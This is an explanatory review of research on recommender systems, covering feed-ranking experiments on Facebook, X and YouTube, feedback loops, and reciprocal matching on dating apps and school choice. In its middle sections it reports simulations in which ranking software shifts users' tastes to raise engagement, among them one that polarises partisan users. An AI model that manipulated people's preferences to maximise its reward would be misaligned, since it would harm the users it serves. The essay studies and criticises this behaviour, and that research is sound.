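The X result was surprising because a much larger project had found no political effects. Academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), they moved some consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

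Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but for three months had it rank posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. These sources made up 36% of what those users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Among 23,377 users, the researchers found no effect on any of the eight measures of political attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Reducing the number of reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a podcast interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on all of these experiments.

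Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution, but the terms set fairly strict limits on its influence. In the study of like-minded sources, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and text, Meta could not block publication, and the academics received no payment from the project.

The Meta and X results conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues took ranked feeds away from people who were used to them, Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, and neither found a change in political opinions. Affective polarisation did not change on any of the platforms either. The results differ only on opinions about policy and current events among people who switched an algorithm on, and the Meta experiments included no such people.

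The platforms differed as well. In 2020, political content made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw, whereas about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. X's algorithm also favoured conservative content for both Democrats and Republicans. If an algorithm instead gave each side more of its own material, it might push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

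Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 people but could confidently rule out only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations, the same size as the estimated effect on X's combined index. The two measures cover different attitudes, but even a study this large could have missed an influence slightly weaker than X's.

Facebook's algorithm may never have had any political effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, one of which reduced political polarisation in 2018. If the account-following explanation is right, leaving should have a political effect, because people lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. But they also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the algorithm in particular.

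### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Research has eased another common worry, that video recommendations lead people step by step towards extremism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the case for this worry in 2018, writing that YouTube seemed to "constantly up the stakes" whatever a person watched. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews later studies in which viewers reached extreme videos mainly through subscriptions and links from other sites. In one of them, researchers used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing to separate the algorithm's influence from the users' own choices, and found that users' preferences mattered more.

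Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommended videos change people's minds, which studies that only trace what people watch don't do. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant saw an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others, three did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

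The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose a 12-percentage-point smaller share of liberal videos than conservatives with balanced recommendations, about the difference that random clicking would have produced. Among liberals, slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos by 6 points. In one of the experiments, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7 minutes longer when their recommendations were slanted.

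Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes. The researchers placed opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their three experiments with slanted recommendations could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant effects of the slant on opinions, 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. The method could detect persuasion, since the side taken by the opening video slightly affected moderates' opinions in some conditions.

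A fourth experiment gave participants no choice of videos and showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence on the minimum wage. The videos either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level, which made no detectable difference to participants' views. The researchers also analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

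This is good evidence against the idea that a single evening of recommendations radicalises large numbers of people. But Liu and colleagues collected recommendations that YouTube had not tailored to anyone's viewing history, and another team, whose automated accounts followed one recommendation after another, had found that the recommendations became slightly more extreme. For ethical reasons, Liu's team also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, on which people may have less settled opinions. They say they cannot rule out effects on a small group of unusually susceptible viewers. If one viewer in a thousand became an extremist, the average attitude of several thousand participants would barely change, but on a platform with 2 billion users that would be 2 million people.

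### Years, populations and people who never left

None of these experiments changed anyone's feed for longer than about three months. The seven-week X result can't be scaled up in proportion to a decade, because people may follow most of their new accounts in the first few weeks. The effect could also grow over time, because the accounts a person follows influence what the algorithm shows next. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that a short campaign on a video platform changed usage for weeks after it ended because the algorithm had learned from people's responses.

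Effects on whole populations are even harder to detect. Kalra changed the feeds of 1% of TipTop's users, so video makers had no reason to make different videos. Ranking can change what people produce, as Facebook's researchers warned when publishers turned to outrage to attract comments. If that outrage made the whole country angrier, it would affect people with algorithmic and chronological feeds alike, and an experiment comparing the two groups would show no difference. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta study of chronological feeds.

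Researchers have studied these wider effects with artificial rankings and simulations. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with more extreme views engaged more, so a ranking that rewarded engagement showed extreme material to everyone else, and some of the more moderate participants then clicked on it too. The setting was deliberately simple, and the effect could be quite different in size on a real platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated moving every user to a chronological feed. This reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increased them in about a third of the months simulated. Retweets measure engagement, so the result doesn't show how such a change would affect opinions.

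The most important gap may be the algorithmic feed's effect on people who have never left it, since it is the default on X and three-quarters of the participants were already using it. When an experiment turns the algorithm off for these people, they keep the accounts they have followed and the opinions they have formed since they joined. The evidence about turning it on comes from the quarter who had opted out, who used X more often and read more serious news there than the others did. They may have been unusually hard to influence, or unusually attentive to politics and so easier to influence. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning new members to one feed or the other on the day they join, before the algorithm has affected whom they follow.

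## Feedback loops and changing tastes

A recommender system learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped produce. It shows a viewer some videos, records what she does, retrains on that data and uses the new predictions to choose what she sees next. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this feedback loop with linked equations. At each step, the viewer's tastes depend on her previous tastes and what the system showed her, while the system's predictions depend on its previous predictions and what she did.

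The loop can distort the predictions even if her tastes never change. Suppose she likes cookery and astronomy equally and watches half of the videos she is shown on each. The system shows her ten of each, and by chance she watches six on cookery and four on astronomy. If it then shows her only cookery because that did better, its estimate for cookery will fall towards 50% with more data, but its estimate for astronomy will stay at 40% because it gets no new data. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias, in which the records don't show whether someone didn't watch a video because she disliked it or because she was never shown it.

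The research reviewed in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) is divided on whether feeds get narrower over time, and much of the evidence for narrowing comes from simulations whose assumptions may not hold for real users. The two months of updates at Netflix spread viewing over more titles.

### A sleep campaign that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, recruited 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. The platform ran the campaign as a randomised experiment, which Luo analysed. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus put some clips into feeds that would otherwise have left them out. It ended once a user had received one of the clips, so it changed at most one of the roughly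 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

Luo compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Those averages cover the whole group, but only 18% of it received a reminder, and about 2% of the comparison group also came across one. Luo estimates that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the bonus.

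Total use stayed between 0.8% and 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, after which the difference was too small to detect. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and still 3.6% higher in the eighth. The reminders may have worked as intended on people who had not used the app late at night the week before. These people used it about 2% less at night during the campaign, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

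### An overlooked taste or a new habit

Luo argues that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos and had no way to detect this. The campaign forced it to show one, people responded, and the system learned from their response.

Luo sets this out in a formal model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the ideal share of celebrity-related videos in someone's feed is 0.6, but the system estimates it at 0.2. Because the system shows few such videos, an ordinary week provides little evidence and moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to the truth, to 0.24. Changing a ranking policy is costly, so suppose the platform ignores any movement smaller than 0.1 and leaves the feed as it was. The campaign provides stronger evidence, which moves the estimate halfway to the truth, to 0.4, and the platform updates the feed. Luo measures how well a feed suits someone as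 1 minus the square of the gap between the ideal share and the actual one. That figure rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and the person watches more even after the reminders have stopped.

Novelty is a poor explanation because it would have caused a burst of interest in the reminders themselves. If the celebrities had persuaded people that late-night entertainment was worth staying up for, the effect should have faded as people forgot the message. Neither explanation accounts for the changes in the rest of the feed, where games, anime and sport took up a larger share of recommendations over the following eight weeks, while books, cars and news took up less. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same, so people had probably not just grown fonder of the app.

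But Luo inferred the update to the algorithm from these patterns and did not observe it. Some of the patterns also fit the theory poorly. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03% of recommendations, and after the campaign its share rose by only 0.58% of that amount. For someone who gets 400 videos a day, this is about one extra celebrity video every three weeks, while the increase for games was more than half a video a day. The theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

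Luo answers that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category. People did watch a larger proportion of its recommendations in almost every category, but that could equally mean they had become less choosy.

Habit is harder to dismiss than novelty or persuasion. People who stay up late for a week may keep doing so, and the experiment that paid smartphone users to cut back also pointed to habit. Luo argues that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. But if people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime, later nights alone would change the mix. The random assignment leaves little doubt that a campaign for sleep increased use for weeks. It is plausible that this happened because the algorithm learned from the late-night viewing, but the evidence for that is weaker.

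### Planning ten days ahead

In Luo's model, the viewer's taste is fixed and only the system's estimate of it changes. Suppose instead that what people watch can change what they like. A viewer watches 10 minutes a day if the system serves her present taste. The system could instead show her something else for three days. She would watch only 6 minutes a day during that time, but she would develop a new taste, and she would watch 14 minutes a day once the system served it.

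| Course | Days 1–3 | Days 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the present taste | 3 × 10 = 30 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 100 |
| Change the taste | 3 × 6 = 18 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 116 |

A ranker that looks one step ahead compares 10 minutes with 6 and serves her present taste, while one that maximises the ten-day total changes it. Both courses reach a total of 60 minutes on day six, so any longer horizon favours the change. Even if the three dull days might drive her away for good, changing her taste gives the higher average ten-day total as long as the chance of that is below about 16%.

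This can happen without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over many steps. The software only has to pick up the pattern that 6-minute days of a certain kind tend to come before 14-minute days, which requires no concept of taste and no plan to change it.

The calculation would be the same whether the new taste was for documentaries or conspiracy theories. The new taste may lead to more viewing time because the catalogue has more to suit it, because it is stronger, or because it makes the viewer's choices easier to predict.

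### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies should estimate how a ranker would change people's tastes before deploying it. They tested their method on simulated users because they needed to know users' true tastes, which no company can observe.

Each user's taste and each item were points on a circle, and an item got more engagement the closer it was to the user's taste. Tastes drifted towards whatever users expected the feed to offer, based on an economic theory that people adopt preferences that are convenient to hold. All users started near the same point, but the researchers made them more predictable around two other points, so a ranker could get more engagement by moving users there.

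They then trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. It inferred tastes from choices and predicted how those tastes would develop under a ranker that nobody had yet used. To judge the predicted changes, Carroll and colleagues compared them with two "safe" alternatives: tastes that stay as they were at the start, and tastes as they would develop under random recommendations. The penalty works by rewarding a ranker for items that would also have appealed to people with the safe tastes. These are the results when the researchers used the simulated users' true tastes:

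| Ranker | Engagement, by tastes at the time | Same items, by starting tastes | Same items, by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so that they enjoyed things that had been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step ranker also changed their tastes, though less, and it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Optimizing only one step ahead therefore doesn't guarantee that tastes stay the same.

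The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also cut engagement by about 30%, to below even that of the one-step ranker. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but Netflix's engineers worked for two months to gain 0.37%, so few companies would voluntarily accept a loss that large.

A real company would also have to rely on estimated tastes. When the researchers used estimates, their method still put the rankers in the right order, but it overrated the worst of them. It gave an unpenalised long-horizon ranker a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true score was 3.36.

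Random recommendations are a questionable standard for how tastes would develop "naturally". In Kalra's experiment on TipTop, some users saw more hateful material in random posts than they had in the ranked feed. Carroll and colleagues offer random recommendations only as an approximation to having no recommender. They also acknowledge designing their simulation so that a long-horizon ranker would act on its incentive to shift tastes. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

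### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes a ranker that exploits changing tastes from one that merely causes them to change. Its definition compares the ranker with a hypothetical version trained in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people later like. If the real ranker would ever recommend something different from the hypothetical one, it is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering. The definition doesn't require intent or harm, so a music service that had learned to introduce people to jazz in easy stages would meet it.

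Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from "strong left" to "strong right", and a ranker that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They added a rule, based on research into social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

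The ranker learned a strategy in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed different articles to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and this made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked. For right-wing users, the sides were reversed. For the centrist, whose tastes the rule did not affect, the ranker served the existing preference. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training data.

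So a standard algorithm can discover this strategy without anyone describing it. But the researchers built the effect it exploits into the simulation, and made it far stronger than anything in the experiments with real feeds, where slanted recommendations hardly moved opinions. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because retraining kept leading to the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. It also means that a company could give up the polarising strategy without losing many clicks, at least in this simulation.

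One possible remedy is to reward the ranker for the clicks it would have received from the user's earlier tastes, so that it gains nothing directly by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, however, that someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would then keep getting the feed of a person who isn't.

### What is known about real systems

Both simulations show what software can learn if people respond as the programmers specified, but they are not evidence that a real platform has deliberately changed anyone's tastes.

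Some platforms have built rankers that could, in principle, respond to the incentive. Google researchers Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) described one in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, presenting it as a way to handle catalogues of many millions of items and correct for biases in recorded behaviour. The following February, the lead author, Minmin Chen, told an AI conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state", and contrasted this with recommending familiar content (New York Times, *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, 2019). Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, wrote that the algorithm's purpose was to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site.

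If that description is right, YouTube hoped to change what people watched. But "state" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation the software is acting in, and leading someone to unfamiliar videos may only mean adding variety to a repetitive feed. The remark describes an aim and includes no measurement of whether tastes changed or whether viewers minded.

YouTube also had a more benign reason to optimize for the longer term, which was to avoid clickbait, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). A misleading title gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a ranker that considers only the next step will favor it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Shortening the horizon would remove some incentives to influence people and strengthen others.

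Researchers disagree about how widely recommenders use reinforcement learning. De Pasquale and colleagues describe it as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, while Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use it. Both could be right if a few very large companies use it for parts of their service. A company can also optimize for long-term behavior by adjusting its system by hand. X's published formula scores a viewer's likely reactions to one post at a time, but if engineers keep whichever weights bring people back most often over several months, they may unknowingly favor weights that change people's tastes.

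To detect a change in taste, researchers could give users of two different rankers the same feed for a while and check whether they still choose differently. Watching them on their usual feeds isn't enough, because the feeds differ too. For example, the lasting effects of switching on X's algorithm may come from the accounts people followed while it was on, rather than from a change in taste.

### Which tastes should judge the change

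If a company did find that its ranker had changed a viewer's tastes, it would still have to decide whether the change was for the better. The answer depends on whether it judges by her tastes before the change or after it. In the ten-day example, minutes watched can serve as a measure of what the viewing is worth to her.

| Taste that judges all ten days | Serve the present taste | Change the taste |
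|---|---|---|
| The one she started with | 100 | 60 |
| The one she has on each day | 100 | 116 |
| The one she ends up with | 100 | 140 |

A ranker that maximises engagement over a long horizon by default scores each recommendation by the user's taste at the time, since it counts each click when it happens. Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with the example of Bob, who at first would hate to see conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later showing scores +100. The total is positive by the third showing, so the system converts him. Scoring every showing by his final taste would be worse, because his original objection would not count.

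Judging recommendations by Bob's original tastes protects him from conspiracy theories only if the system recorded those tastes before he became a believer. If it recorded them afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back whenever he began to doubt them. Original tastes can also be mistaken. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that kept following this ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life even though he was miserable.

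Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. One uses the tastes a person would have developed without the system, so the system could not help anyone improve on them. The most cautious allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Under that rule, the system could do nothing in Bob's case. Each of the eight either permits influence that people would object to or forbids so much that the system is of little use.

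They also point out that the same numbers could apply to a change most people would welcome. If Bob were steered towards evening runs instead of conspiracy theories, and dreaded them at first but later loved them, changing his tastes would look like a favour. Whether it was a favour would depend partly on whether he knew what was happening and could have refused, and his viewing history doesn't record either.

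## Why partners cannot be recommended like videos

A video service can rank videos for each viewer separately, because any number of people can watch the same video. A dating app that ranked people this way would fail many of its members, however well it predicted whom they would like. The woman at the top of a man's list may not be interested in him, and if she is also at the top of many other lists, she won't have time to consider every man who is shown her profile.

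Recommending people to each other, which computer scientists call reciprocal recommendation, succeeds only if both sides agree. *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two difficulties on job sites, where an employer may not want a keen applicant and cannot interview everyone who applies.

### The chance of a mutual like

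Reciprocal recommenders usually predict how likely each person is to want the other, then combine the two predictions into one score. Suppose the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the product, which is the chance that both people say yes, is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

On CoupLink, the Japanese dating service, the product also includes each person's chance of logging in:

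dating rate = (he logs in) × (he likes her) × (she logs in) × (she likes him back)

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the last is the chance that she returns his like once she has seen it. Sekiya and colleagues call a mutual like a "date".

A simulation of one day on CoupLink included about 8,000 men and 5,000 women from Kanto, the region around Tokyo. When the software ranked women only by how likely each man was to like them, women received 5.4 likes each on average, but men got only 0.04 mutual likes each. Ranking by the dating rate cut the likes to 3.7 but tripled the mutual likes to 0.12, so a company that chose its ranking by counting likes would pick the one that produced fewer mutual likes.

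An American dating company with about 800,000 active users saw a similar benefit in practice. Its app shows each person only three to nine profiles a day, so a profile that doesn't lead to a match wastes a scarce slot. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) gave the company an algorithm that estimated individual taste better and also accounted for the chance of a returned like and how often people logged in. In two field experiments, the cities that used it had at least 27% more matches than they would have with the company's own algorithm.

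The same study found that each additional recent match made a person at least 3% less likely to like the next profile. The new algorithm also took this into account. Based on simulations, this adjustment accounted for about a fifth of the improvement.

### One popular woman and ten men

A mutual like is worth less to a man if the woman has many other mutual likes. To quantify this, Sekiya and colleagues assume that a woman with several mutual likes in a day picks one of the men at random to get to know. They call the result an "effective date".

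Suppose a man and a woman have liked each other. If she has no other mutual likes that day, he is certain to be the one she picks. With one rival his chance is a half, with two it is a third, and so on. Averaging over the likely number of rivals gives a discount that depends only on m, the number of mutual likes she can expect that day:

discount = (1 − e^(−m)) / m

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The discount is 0.95 when m is 0.1, 0.63 when m is 1, and 0.32 when m is 3. Multiplying the discount by m gives the woman's expected number of effective dates, 1 − e^(−m), which stays below one no matter how many men the app sends her.

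Suppose ten men each have a 0.3 chance of a mutual like with one popular woman and a 0.2 chance with each of ten other women. The app recommends one woman to each man. It can recommend the popular woman to several men, but it recommends each of the other women to at most one.

| Men sent to the popular woman | Expected mutual likes | Effective dates, by the formula | Effective dates, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
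| 10 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.90 | 2.11 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

Sending all ten men to the popular woman produces the most mutual likes and the fewest effective dates. Spreading them out nearly doubles the effective dates. Sending her two of them is slightly better still, because otherwise her day goes to waste.

The formula is an approximation that works when each man's chance is small. When the app sends a woman only one man, he has no rivals, but the formula still takes off 9%. On CoupLink, each pair's chance is so low that the error hardly matters.

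If the popular woman were a video that each viewer had a 0.3 chance of enjoying, compared with 0.2 for other videos, the best plan would be to show it to all ten viewers. On average, three would enjoy what they watched instead of two, and no one would enjoy it less because others were watching it too.

The app can go wrong here even if it predicts every man's chances correctly. Each man, considered alone, would do best with the popular woman. But if the app sends all ten men to her, each has roughly a 0.1 chance of an effective date, about half what he would have had elsewhere.

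Sekiya and colleagues assume that women choose at random because this gives a simple discount, not as a claim about how women behave. The size of the discount is open to argument. A woman with three mutual likes can write to all three men, which would make the discount too harsh. She can also choose the one she likes best, and the formula leaves out the benefit of having several men to choose from. A woman with fifty mutual likes may give up and answer nobody, which would make the discount too mild.

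### Limiting exposure

One-sided ranking recommends to each man the women with whom he has the highest dating rates, regardless of whom it recommends to everybody else. CoupLink's existing system was close to this, with a few adjustments to relieve crowding, but it still concentrated attention heavily. In Kanto, the top 0.1% of "receiver-days", which count each woman on each day separately, received 4.6% of all recommendations.

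The standard way to add a limit is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The software uses predictions to simulate each man applying to the women highest on his list, so no real person is rejected. Each woman keeps the best applicants up to her limit, dropping earlier ones if better ones apply later. The men she turns away or drops then apply to the next women on their lists. When the applications stop, the remaining pairs become the day's recommendations.

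Processing millions of applications is slow, but Sekiya and colleagues prove that a shortcut gives the same answer if both sides' lists rank people by the dating rate. The software sorts all possible pairs from the highest dating rate to the lowest and recommends each pair in turn unless the man or the woman has already reached a limit.

Ordinary deferred acceptance limits how many men see each woman, which is a rather crude control. If the limit is 40, a woman with a dating rate of 0.1 with each man can expect four mutual likes, while a woman with a rate of 0.005 can expect only 0.2, yet the app treats both as full. Exposure-constrained deferred acceptance instead limits the expected likes or mutual likes. With a limit of 1.5 expected mutual likes, the app can show the first woman to 15 men and the second to 300. Women also notice how many likes they get, but cannot tell how many men saw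 their profile.

The simulation of Kanto, with up to 65 recommendations for each man, gave these results for one day:

| Method | Mutual likes per man | Effective dates per man | Men with at least one mutual like | Women with at least one mutual like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided ranking by dating rate | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
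| Deferred acceptance, limit of 140 men | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Exposure-constrained, limit of 22 expected likes | 0.105 | 0.060 | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Exposure-constrained, limit of 1.5 expected mutual likes | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

The limit on mutual likes produced about 7% more effective dates than the existing system, but over a fifth fewer mutual likes, and fewer men had any. Whether that is an improvement depends almost entirely on how accurate one thinks the discount is. These limits were the best of those the researchers tried, and tighter ones did worse. In a smaller simulated market, letting only 25 men see each woman produced no more effective dates than one-sided ranking, while a limit of 40 produced about 5% more. The limits that worked best left most women's exposure unchanged.

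### The trial around Tokyo

On 13 January 2026, CoupLink switched Kanto to the version with a limit of 1.5 expected mutual likes. Kansai and Tokai, the regions around Osaka and Nagoya, kept the existing system. The researchers had chosen at random between Kanto and the other two regions combined. They assigned whole areas because men in the same city compete for the same women, so changing the algorithm for some men would also affect the others. According to Sekiya and colleagues' trial registration, about 4,400 men and 11,700 women were active in Kanto, and about 2,300 men and 9,100 women in Kansai and Tokai combined.

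The trial lasted two weeks. The researchers estimated the effect by comparing the change in Kanto with the change in the other area over the same period.

The recommendations shifted as the simulation had predicted, towards fewer expected mutual likes and more expected effective dates. The effects on people's behaviour were less clear. Women each received about 0.26 more likes per day. Effective dates rose by 0.002 per man, too little to distinguish from zero, and there was no clear change in anyone's chance of a mutual like. Women each sent 0.004 fewer messages, and the share of men who sent any fell by 0.1 percentage points, though the evidence for both declines was weak.

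The results look better without the most congested 0.1% of receiver-days. Effective dates then rose by a statistically significant 0.003 per man, and women's chance of at least one mutual like rose by half a percentage point, though the evidence for this increase was weaker. The decline in messaging disappeared. Excluding the top 0.5% or 1% gave similar results.

Sekiya and colleagues reasonably suggest that the matches the new algorithm gave up may not have been worth much. The old system kept recommending the women at the very top because they returned likes unusually often, but their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's.

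Leaving these women out is a problem because the algorithm was designed to reduce their exposure. An analysis without them includes the gains to others but omits most of the losses to men who would have matched with them. The results for all users are a better guide for a company deciding whether to adopt the algorithm, and they don't show a clear gain.

Because the trial covered only two areas, the researchers also cannot separate the algorithm's effect from anything else that happened around Tokyo in those two weeks, and they call their own significance tests suggestive. They had chosen this version of the algorithm based on a measure called average effective dates, but the outcomes they registered in advance include no measure by that name. The trial tracked users only as far as messaging, so nobody knows whether more couples met.

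The approach may work better on other platforms. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, used a different economic model of matching to spread out recommendations on another dating platform. In a large field experiment, their method produced substantially more matched couples than competing algorithms, with less inequality among users.

### Who gains from a crowd

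Congestion harms the people queueing for someone, but that person might enjoy the choice. Lehmann, Terrier and Lalive (2023), in *Costs and Benefits of Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, measured both effects on a dating app similar to Tinder, using data on about 8,800 men and 4,200 women who joined in 2014 and 2015. Men liked 53% of the profiles they saw, while women liked 11%.

A moderator had to approve each new profile, and most people didn't open the app as soon as theirs was approved. By the time they first logged in, women had received 61 likes on average and men three.

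Popular women may be choosier, so comparing women with many likes to women with few would be misleading. The economists instead used the number of men who happened to be on the app in the 24 hours after a woman created her profile. A woman who joined on a busy day got more likes for reasons that had little to do with her. This method assumes that women who join on busy days resemble those who join on quiet ones, which appeared to be roughly true, although the women who joined on busy days were very slightly older.

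For a man who had liked a woman, 100 extra likes from other men had these effects:

| Outcome for the man | Average | Effect of 100 extra likes |
|---|---|---|
| She ever sees his profile | 51% | down 23 percentage points |
| She likes him back | 4.6% | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Time until they match, if they do | 1.8 days | up 1.9 days |

His chance of a match therefore roughly halved, mainly because women who had more likes were less likely to get as far as his profile. They became hardly any choosier.

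Women as a whole gained nothing measurable from the extra likes, but those who spent less than about seven seconds on each profile did benefit. For them, 100 extra likes raised by 38 percentage points the share of men in their first session who had already liked them, so they could match instantly with many more of the men they saw. Women who took longer did not get this benefit.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that reducing congestion could hurt the women who benefit from congestion, particularly if the reduction keeps away men they would have liked. But the evidence of congestion's benefit is weaker than the evidence of its harm. The evidence of benefit shows that women who screened quickly saw more men who were interested in them, but not that they found better partners.

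### Who bears the cost of rationing

When an app limits how many men see a popular woman, she may have fewer men to choose from, and some men get a less suitable recommendation than they otherwise would. Those who gain most are women the old system rarely showed and men who no longer compete with many others. CoupLink didn't tell its users which algorithm was active in their area, so nobody in the trial could object if it left them worse off.

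Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, proposes a test for whether an app has sacrificed one user to give others a better chance. A user's own list of recommendations affects their prospects directly, while other users' lists do so indirectly by changing the competition. Tomita argues that a platform should worry most about the direct effect, because people can see their own list and will resent a bad one. A set of lists passes the test if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user would expect more matches from a different list while everyone else's stayed the same.

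If success means an effective date, the example of the ten men shows how much passing such a test could lower the total. The total was highest, at 2.11 effective dates, when the app sent two men to the popular woman. But each of the other eight has a 0.20 chance where he is and would have a 0.22 chance if the app sent him to her as well. He can fairly complain that the app is holding him back for the sake of the total. If the app sends her three men, the total falls to 2.06, but nobody can do better by switching, because a fourth man would have only a 0.19 chance with her. In this case, the total falls by about 2% when the app avoids sacrificing anyone, though the loss could easily be greater in a real market with larger differences between people.

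Equal exposure may not be the right goal either. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* uses a mathematical model and simulations to argue that some bias against unpopular users can increase both a platform's revenue and its users' chances of finding a partner. Popular users attract likes and keep others interested, and the bias helps as long as they do not become "out of reach". This is consistent with the CoupLink simulation, in which loose limits did best, but it does little for the users whom the app seldom shows.

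Ignoring congestion also harms people, sometimes those with the fewest options. New York City uses a matching algorithm to assign pupils to more than 900 high school programmes, and tells applicants whether their chance of a place at each is high (at least 99%), medium or low. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if the city recommended to each pupil every good nearby programme where they had a high chance of getting in. As more pupils followed the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply. Pupils with few good programmes nearby suffered most, because the advice sent them all to the same ones.

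The researchers then capped the number of recommendations for each programme and ran a randomised trial with the city. Of the 444 applicants who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the 822 applicants in the control group applied to one they would have been recommended. In the two groups, 5.6% and 3.3% got a place at such a programme, a difference that could be due to chance. No recommended programme turned down any of the 444, which is reassuring, but they were too few in such a large city to test the caps severely.

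### Advice to the unemployed

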